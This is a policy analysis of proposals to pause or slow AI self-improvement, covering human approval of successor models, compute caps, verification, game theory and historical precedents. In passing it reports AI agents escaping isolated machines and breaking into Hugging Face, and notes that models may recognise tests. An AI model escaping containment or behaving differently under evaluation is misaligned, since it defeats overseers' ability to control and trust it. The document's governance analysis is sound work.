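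The signers wanted time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought neither would restrain a self-improving superintelligence. If he is right, companies could spend the whole pause on these measures and resume with the danger unchanged.

IFP discussed the statement in August and called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. In IFP's own version, analysts would first specify which automated research is likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for it. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safer uses. IFP adds that AI could still improve much faster under this arrangement than it does today.

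A threshold could also help people who disagree about the danger accept the same rule. Someone who expects automation to speed up research only slightly loses little by agreeing to a threshold well above that, because they would expect no company to reach it. IFP has not yet said where the thresholds should be, or whether they should depend on the speed of research or on the kind of capability the research is meant to produce.

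### Calls to limit recursive self-improvement

On 3 September 2026, five state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement at once, with independent verification (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted the companies to cooperate until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capabilities. Safety and capabilities are hard to compare because they have no common unit. If the condition is about current speed, a company that stopped all capabilities work would meet it immediately, even if it had solved none of its existing safety problems.

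That month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow improvements in capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They also asked governments to coordinate standards and to explore creating an international institution that could bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They did not mention recursive self-improvement or ask anyone to slow down. Testing before deployment would be a mild restriction, and it might miss automated research altogether, because a company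 can use a model in its own research for months without releasing it.

Others went further. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, had already called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" (UN News, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026). *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response to the leaders' call, cites Türk and urges countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe.

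AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which other organisations and experts also signed, sets a similar condition but would have a different party judge whether it is met. Its signers object that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to set a common threshold that independent bodies can verify, and an authority whose powers cover models that companies use only internally. Neither statement explains whether to "limit" recursive self-improvement means to forbid it, which would be a pause, or only to slow it down, which would be a temporary form of pacing.

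| Proposal | What stops or slows | For how long | Trigger | What would lift it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Immediate | A date | Companies, or governments if companies refuse |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Open-ended | Immediate | Scientific consensus on safety and public support | Not specified |
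| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | An international agreement | A record of success in alignment, and controls on misuse | A council led by the United States and China |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Frontier development, if necessary | Temporary | Not specified | Institutions and alignment research catch up | Not specified |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Governments, with American support |
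| IFP, August 2026 | The riskiest automated research | While it remains too risky | A company crosses a threshold | Safer models or a more resilient society | Government analysts set guidelines |
| State lawmakers, September 2026 | The pace of frontier development | Open-ended | Immediate | Safety progress overtakes the race | Companies, with outside verification |
| Heads of state, September 2026 | Deployment of untested models | Permanent | Each new model | Passing the tests | Companies, governments and perhaps a new institution |
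| Brakel, September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | Open-ended | Immediate | Research that makes it safe | Companies, under pressure from governments |
| AI Safety Connect, September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | Open-ended | A common threshold | Evidence that it is safe | Governments and an independent authority |
| Ralston, November 2026 | Recursive self-improvement and general superintelligence | Open-ended | Immediate | Clear evidence of safety | Individual researchers |

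The disagreement over Amodei's second essay on pacing shows how much depends on the expected wait. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed AI could be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international agreement. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. His pause could therefore end for a reason unrelated to safety.

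### Where to draw the line

An inspector must be able to tell whether a company is obeying a restriction. A rule against any use of AI in AI research would be clear but would stop nearly all of that research. AFP's *Anthropic says AI systems moving towards building themselves* (2026) reports that Claude collaborates with staff on more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development tasks. The table shows how four narrower rules would apply to three hard cases.

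| Line | A coding assistant that AI researchers use | Automated tuning of an existing model | A person who approves everything unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each successor | Allowed | Depends on whether a tuned model counts as a successor | Satisfies the rule but provides no protection |
| Cap on computing power for automated research | Allowed, but hard to count | Allowed if it is cheap | Makes no difference, because the cap still applies |
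| Limit on speed | Researchers use an older model during the wait | Depends on whether a tuned model counts as new | The wait still applies, but nobody makes use of it |
| Ban on the closed loop alone | Allowed | Banned if the tuned model goes on to tune itself | Satisfies the rule |

Requiring human approval works well for the coding assistant, because the assistant can write any amount of code while a person still decides whether to use the next model. Tuning is harder to regulate, because a company could describe each round of further training as an update to an already approved model. If each update made the model 1% better at research, 70 updates would make it twice as good, but no single update would look like a successor. The rule should therefore require approval whenever a company wants to use newly trained parameters in its research, however small the change.

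A reviewer is likely to end up approving everything unread, especially at a company in a hurry. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, observes that people are losing the ability and the will to take "true ownership" of research that models carry out. An inspector could check for this by planting faults, as airport security services insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If a careful reviewer catches 80% of planted faults, the chance of missing five in a row is about 1 in 3,000, whereas someone who reads nothing will miss them all. However, inspectors can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, so this tests whether reviewers are paying attention, not whether they would notice a new kind of fault.

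The main attraction of a cap on computing power is that it does not depend on anyone's diligence. But the same chips may both serve customers and run experiments, and when a researcher works with an assistant all day, it is unclear how much of that work counts as automated. The cap also weakens as software improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, after three years an unchanged cap would allow models that would originally have needed 27 times as much computing to train. A regulator could lower the cap every year to compensate. But the cap would be most needed once an automated pipeline succeeded, and that pipeline would make software improve faster than the historical trend, so the cap would then weaken more quickly.

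Anthropic is already experimenting with a limit on speed. It will not use a new model for the first 14 days after training if the model advances the frontier of capabilities in research on improving future models' capabilities. Amodei proposed a waiting period as part of a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as the fourth of five principles for legislation. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasoning that even this 14-day delay prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next, and gives researchers more time to study the new model.

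This line is stricter about coding assistants than the others, because capabilities researchers cannot use the new model even to write code. But they can keep working with the previous one. If the new model would make research 50% faster, a two-week wait sets them back by less than five days. The promise also covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company might not have to wait to use a series of small improvements.

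Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability once recursive self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add at most 84 days. Amodei's essay also mentions a wait of 60 days or more, which would add about a year over six generations. That could make a real difference if people used the time to examine each model and could refuse to proceed.

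A ban on the closed loop alone interferes least with current research but is also the easiest to evade. A company could comply by leaving one trivial step to an employee, such as naming the next model. Read literally, the ban might also catch harmless programs that repeatedly retrain a spam filter without supervision. A better version would specify which step needs a person and apply only to models that take part in AI research, which would make it a requirement for human approval.

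Reece quotes OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman as proposing a different approach, "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety techniques improve. These limits would apply whether people or machines did the research. But someone would have to measure a model's intelligence before it exceeded the limit, and a fast pipeline might produce a model that exceeds it between tests.

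Requiring a person to approve each successor is the best of these lines, because the reviewer can catch an error before it passes from one model to the next. The requirement needs a minimum wait, so that the reviewer has time to read, and planted faults, so that an inspector can check whether the reviewer read carefully. A cap on computing power would be a useful addition in case both fail.

### The pause in DNA research

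Perrow placed DNA research among the technologies to restrict. It is also the best-known case of scientists pausing dangerous work and then resuming it under rules. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, called recombinant DNA, and copy it inside bacteria. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer.

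In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The scientists wanted the moratorium to last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or had found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They also proposed an international meeting early the next year. Several of them were giving up experiments of their own, and other researchers generally complied.

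About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They still did not know how dangerous the experiments were, but they agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, and that a few of the most dangerous experiments should stay on hold.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American research, replaced the pause with a restriction in 1976 by issuing detailed guidelines. These set four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary benches to sealed facilities, and also required weakened bacteria for riskier experiments. One such strain needed nutrients that the human gut does not supply. As evidence grew that the hazards were smaller than many had feared, the NIH relaxed the rules in stages, and by the mid-1980s most experiments needed only modest precautions.

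The pause on recombinant DNA experiments could end quickly partly because its condition was modest. Researchers had to evaluate the hazards better or contain them, but did not have to prove that the experiments were safe. At Asilomar they accepted containment in place of knowledge they lacked. The scientific consensus or clear evidence of safety called for in AI is a much stricter condition. A stricter condition is reasonable if the possible harm is greater, but it also makes a permanent stop more likely.

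The moratorium was also narrow, so most of biology continued and nobody had to give up much while waiting. A pause in full automation would be similarly narrow, since companies could keep using AI under human supervision. A halt to all large training runs would be broader, and the losses it caused would create much more pressure to end it early.

Containment is harder for AI than it was for DNA research. Bacteria weakened so that they could not survive in a gut were still useful for copying DNA in a laboratory. An automated researcher is useful because it can write software, find ways around obstacles and work for long periods without help, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face used the same abilities. A company can remove some dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus, without making its research agents worse, but removing their skill with computers would make them worse at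 research. Isolated machines are closer to the sealed laboratories used for DNA research, but OpenAI's agents escaped from the isolated machines they ran on.

In the 1970s, the NIH could refuse to fund scientists who broke its guidelines. The guidelines did not bind private companies, which followed them voluntarily. AI companies mostly pay for their own research, so a government would need new legal powers to have similar influence over them.

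Perrow thought biologists had relaxed too soon. Since then, laboratories have done an enormous number of these experiments without any known accident of the kind Berg and the other scientists feared. This record suggests that the NIH was right to relax most of the rules.

The evidence could build up because the bacteria stayed much the same. In one test in the late 1970s, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* under strict containment and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself, and the result still applied to the same laboratory strain years later. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a reassuring result for one model is much weaker evidence about its successor. Researchers would need to repeat their tests on each new model, and each model would probably be better than the last at recognising a test.

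## Whether a limit would hold among competitors

A rule requiring human approval of every new model would slow down whoever obeyed it, and a rival who ignored it might overtake them. Many supporters of a slowdown accept this. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone.

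### Perrow's reply about Japan

Perrow answered a similar argument in 1984. American and Japanese companies were racing to sell the products of genetic engineering, and American investors could argue that they would win only under looser safety rules. According to the 1985 review of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow replied that the public would get the same benefits whether it bought the products from Japanese or American firms. Stricter rules might cost American companies money and indirectly harm the economy, but he thought the lower risk of a catastrophic accident would outweigh this.

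His reply works well when the competitors are in the same country. Patients do not care which American company's model helped find their medicine, and an American law would apply to all the companies. IFP thinks the government may be able to enforce such a law today through the threat of legal action.

Between countries, the reply holds only if the foreign product is for sale. In June 2026 the United States Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from every customer, as Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) recounts. A country that had planned to buy the benefits from America would have had to do without them. A rival government might also use its best models for hacking or weapons design.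 Such uses would not be accidents, but the fear of them makes the technology harder to give up.

Perrow also assumed that strict rules at home would make people at home safer. Suppose two countries each run one pipeline, and each pipeline has a 1% yearly chance of an accident that reaches everyone. If one country stops, the total risk falls from about 2% to 1%. But if the other country doubles its own risk by hiring the first country's researchers and taking over its customers, the total goes back to about 2%. Perrow's reply already had this weakness in 1984, because a microbe that escaped in Japan could have reached America.

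The larger a country's lead, the more it can slow down without being overtaken. IFP estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind American ones, and Scher and colleagues think that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months. That is far too short for a halt lasting years, but long enough for some restrictions, such as a 14-day wait after each new model. IFP thinks tighter export controls and measures against copying could extend the lead to more than two years in the best case. Theft could end the lead much sooner, because AI companies cannot yet stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models.

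### A two-developer example

Suppose two developers each decide whether to limit their automated research or proceed at full speed. If both limit it, each gets a benefit of 3. If only one proceeds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both proceed, neither gains an advantage, and each gets 1. An accident would harm both, whoever caused it, so each also loses *x*, the expected harm from accidents, for every developer that proceeds. The table shows what one developer gets.

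| Its choice | The other limits | The other proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 3 | −*x* |
| Proceed | 4 − *x* | 1 − 2*x* |

If *x* is 0.5, each developer does better by proceeding, whatever the other does. Proceeding brings 3.5 instead of 3 if the other limits its research, and 0 instead of −0.5 if the other proceeds. In this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore proceed and get 0, although each would have got 3 if both had limited their research.

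If *x* is 1.5, limiting is better whatever the other developer does. A developer that limits gets 3 instead of 2.5 if the other limits, and −1.5 instead of −2 if the other proceeds. The better choice changes at *x* = 1 in both columns. Limiting can be better even if disaster is not certain. For example, if an accident would mean a loss of 10, limiting is better when the chance that proceeding causes one is more than 10%.

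Developers' beliefs about the danger can therefore determine whether they need an agreement to stop. Those who think *x* is 0.5 need one, along with a way to catch cheats. Those who think it is 1.5 would stop without one, so anyone who wants the others to stop might do better to look for convincing evidence of the danger. If two developers disagree, with one believing each figure, only the more worried one stops.

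The result also depends on how the losses from accidents add up. Suppose the worst accident would be so bad that a second developer's recklessness could hardly make it worse, so each developer loses *x* only once, even if both proceed. If *x* is 5, each gets 3 if both limit and −4 if both proceed. A developer gets −1 if it alone proceeds and −5 if it alone limits, so each does best by doing what the other does. Each would limit if it were confident that the other would, and game theorists call this an assurance game. Anthropic took a similar position in June 2026, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In this version of the game, verification is essential even if everyone agrees that the danger is great.

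The model leaves out a lot. There are more than two developers, some are ahead of others, and they can limit their research by different amounts. They also choose repeatedly, so one can respond if another cheats. Perrow would object most that the model leaves out bystanders and future generations, since *x* includes only what the developers would lose. A company may behave as if *x* were 0.5 when the loss to society is a hundred times greater. A government could correct this with a fine. If *x* is 0.5, a fine of 1 for proceeding makes limiting the better choice in both columns, but no government can fine companies everywhere.

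### What inspectors would have to see

Hardware is the easiest to check. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centres that hold them use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues want governments to find existing chips through supply records, compulsory reporting, power use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Under their proposal, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips.

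It is much harder to check what the chips are doing. IFP describes four methods.

| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Devices record a data centre's power use, which shows whether it is training models or running them | A company might disguise one kind of work as the other |
| Checks built into chips | Secure hardware confirms facts about the code without revealing it | Present chips can do this only to a limited extent |
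| Spot checks | Inspectors automatically repeat a small sample of the work and compare the results | They can sample only the data centres they know about |
| AI inspectors | A trusted AI examines confidential systems, reports only whether the owner broke the agreement, and then wipes its memory | The owner might manipulate it |

None of these methods is mature. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification, and most of the promising ideas have not become working prototypes. IFP wants the American government and industry to build a verifiable data centre. It also proposes a contest in which teams make mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that someone else cheated.

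A power meter might reveal the training of a new model, but it probably could not show whether 10,000 agents were doing AI research or working for customers. Training produces large, coordinated peaks in power use because thousands of chips work in step, while serving customers usually takes less power, and the amount varies less. An agent that designs experiments is a finished model running on chips, just like one that answers customers.

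Ideas are even harder to monitor, because researchers can develop some better training methods on very little hardware. Scher and colleagues would restrict this research too. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check whether permitted training runs used unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research. Automation weakens this plan, because a country with capable research agents needs fewer of those people.

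Some work may also be closed to foreign inspectors. Fudan University's researchers point out that in May 2026 eight American technology companies agreed to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified networks. They also doubt Anthropic's comparison with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors verified the destruction of missiles. Missiles changed slowly, they argue, whereas AI could go through several generations while governments negotiated. This is a good argument against rules that name particular models, but it matters less for rules about chips or human approval, which could stay the same as models changed.

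IFP thinks that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give up only full automation, because a requirement for human approval is hard to verify in another country. Shutting down data centres is relatively easy to verify, but it would sacrifice much of what AI offers, far more than requiring human approval would.

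### Restarting after a stop

A stop can also make later progress more abrupt. Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years but let researchers keep improving their methods and let companies keep buying chips. If the computing needed to reach a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, and the supply of computing power keeps doubling every seven months, the combined gain is

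3² × 2^(24/7) ≈ 97

over the two years. Without the ban, a company that trained a new model every three months would have spread this gain over eight models, each with about 1.8 times the effective computing power of the last. After the ban, it could get the whole 97-fold increase in its first new model. IFP thinks training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, which would make the jump more than a thousandfold.

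The sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 may have been an accidental example, if it came from two years of accumulated research.

Governments could avoid a sudden restart by raising the permitted size of training runs in small steps and testing the models at each stage. This would require them to keep cooperating after the ban, when each would be tempted to skip a step. Scher and colleagues propose also restricting research during the ban, partly because methods sometimes improve suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the required computing to about a seventh, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress.

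Keeping existing chips would also make cheating quicker. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their chips so people could continue using existing AI. They acknowledge that a country might then abandon the agreement and build superintelligence before others could intervene. If the chips and the factories that make them were gone, the country might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

A ban only on full automation would cause a smaller jump, because companies would keep training new models under human supervision and learning from each one. But those models would also get better at research. If the ban ended after five years, the first fully automated pipeline would probably be much faster than one built today. The delay would still be worthwhile if safety methods and society's defences had improved enough in the meantime.

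### What happened to voluntary limits

Several AI companies have promised stronger precautions if their models reach certain thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement has a "High" threshold and a more serious "Critical" one, which a model can reach by being a superhuman research scientist or by greatly speeding up the development of the next generation of models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported in July that none of the models had reached even the High threshold.

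The LessWrong post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a fivefold speed-up, whereas Anthropic's requires only a doubling. It adds that OpenAI does not define a generation precisely and judges for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold. It proposes halting when an independent body finds that models succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person two months. That limit would be easier to check, although success on long tasks is only indirect evidence that AI can run a whole research programme.

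A company might still release a model that reaches a Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model in September.

From 2023, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

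Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its threshold for automated research is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities progress, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In October, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. This suggests that the company may be close to the threshold or past it, although the two comparisons may use different baselines.

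Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic promises to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish a report for outside review. It does not promise to stop, but it does promise to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with a similarly capable model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched. The second promise fits the assurance game, because the company will be careful if it knows that everyone else is.

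The earlier commitment was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that even the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also had a lower threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic said on 10 February 2026 that it had become increasingly difficult to rule out that capability, and the new policy, released two weeks later, omitted that threshold.

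Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that other companies will copy its retreat. They argue that a real pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have led others to act. They also think that a company that blames competition for its decision should campaign harder for regulation that binds its competitors.

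An Anthropic executive defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. One study of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Some of the strongest security measures were also impossible for one company alone. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to see the change more favourably. A threshold that triggers an expensive pause gives a company a reason to deny having reached it, and they would rather Anthropic were honest than left in place a promise it would not follow.

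This is a good defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it also makes voluntary limits look weak. The company gave up its commitment before any rival had forced it to, because it expected competition to make keeping the commitment harmful. The best evidence for voluntary limits is OpenAI's decision to hold back some training after the July incident, despite the cost. But OpenAI was responding to an accident in its own systems, so it had a direct interest in fixing the problem before continuing.

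Pachocki of OpenAI hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and he wants outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce the companies' frameworks. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that this is in tension with Pachocki's view that the need to build defences is the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Any company could use that argument to keep going, however dangerous its rivals' models were.

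### Whom a pause would favour

A limit that freezes everyone's position suits the leader better than the rest. If the trailing developer would get only 1 when both limit, instead of 3, it would do better to stop alongside the leader only if the danger, *x*, were greater than 3. That is three times the earlier threshold.

Researchers at Fudan University suspect that Anthropic's June call for the option to pause served its own interests. Three days before the call, the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, after investors valued it at $965 billion. Five days after the call, it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The researchers argue that a reputation for safety and evidence of rapid progress would both appeal to investors. They also note that Anthropic was helping the American National Security Agency with offensive hacking, and that its two main limits on military use,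 which rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, mostly protect the American public. They conclude that no major state is inclined to restrict itself voluntarily.

This is the view of one university research group, and it does not establish what the Chinese government would accept. Chinese and American companies signed the same voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. The suspicion also exists in the United States, where David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors.

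A company can benefit from a proposal that is also right, so suspicion of its motives tells us little about how dangerous automated research is, but it still makes agreement harder. IFP recommends that the United States tighten controls on chip exports to gain time and bargaining power, and also begin discussing verification with China. Each may be sensible by itself, but Chinese officials could reasonably take the export controls as evidence that verification is meant to keep them behind. Scher and colleagues propose offering other countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and accept that the United States would give up its technological lead. Those terms would be more attractive to China but harder for an American government to sign.

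### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when countries give up a class of technology without inspecting each other. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members, now nearly 190 countries, promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention created no inspectorate, but a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

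The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, without waiting for an agreement. President Nixon's advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that developing them might help poorer countries acquire a cheap means of mass killing. In terms of Perrow's chart, the potential harm was enormous and the United States lost little by giving the weapons up. In terms of the two-developer example, the United States was better off limiting itself whatever the Soviet Union did.

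The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and signed it, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

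Countries tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats and might expose commercial and military secrets. The technical problem was similar to the one with AI chips, because a fermenter looks much the same whether it is growing bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon.

The convention survived the Soviet violation, and no government now openly defends having biological weapons. It also gives researchers and officials a clear rule to appeal to when they suspect a secret programme. A ban on fully automated AI research could have similar effects even if some countries broke it.

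Countries would be more tempted to cheat on a limit on AI, however. Secret stocks of anthrax added little to the power the Soviet Union already had from its nuclear weapons, so America could keep its promise even while the Soviets broke theirs. Secretly automating AI research might give a country better software, weapons and science within a few years, and a rival that suspected this would find it much harder to keep its own promise. Large data centres are easier to find than fermenters, but inspectors also need to be able to tell what the chips are doing. Until they can, the safest limits for a country to adopt are those it would be willing to keep even if others cheated, such as a period of human review shorter than its lead over rivals.
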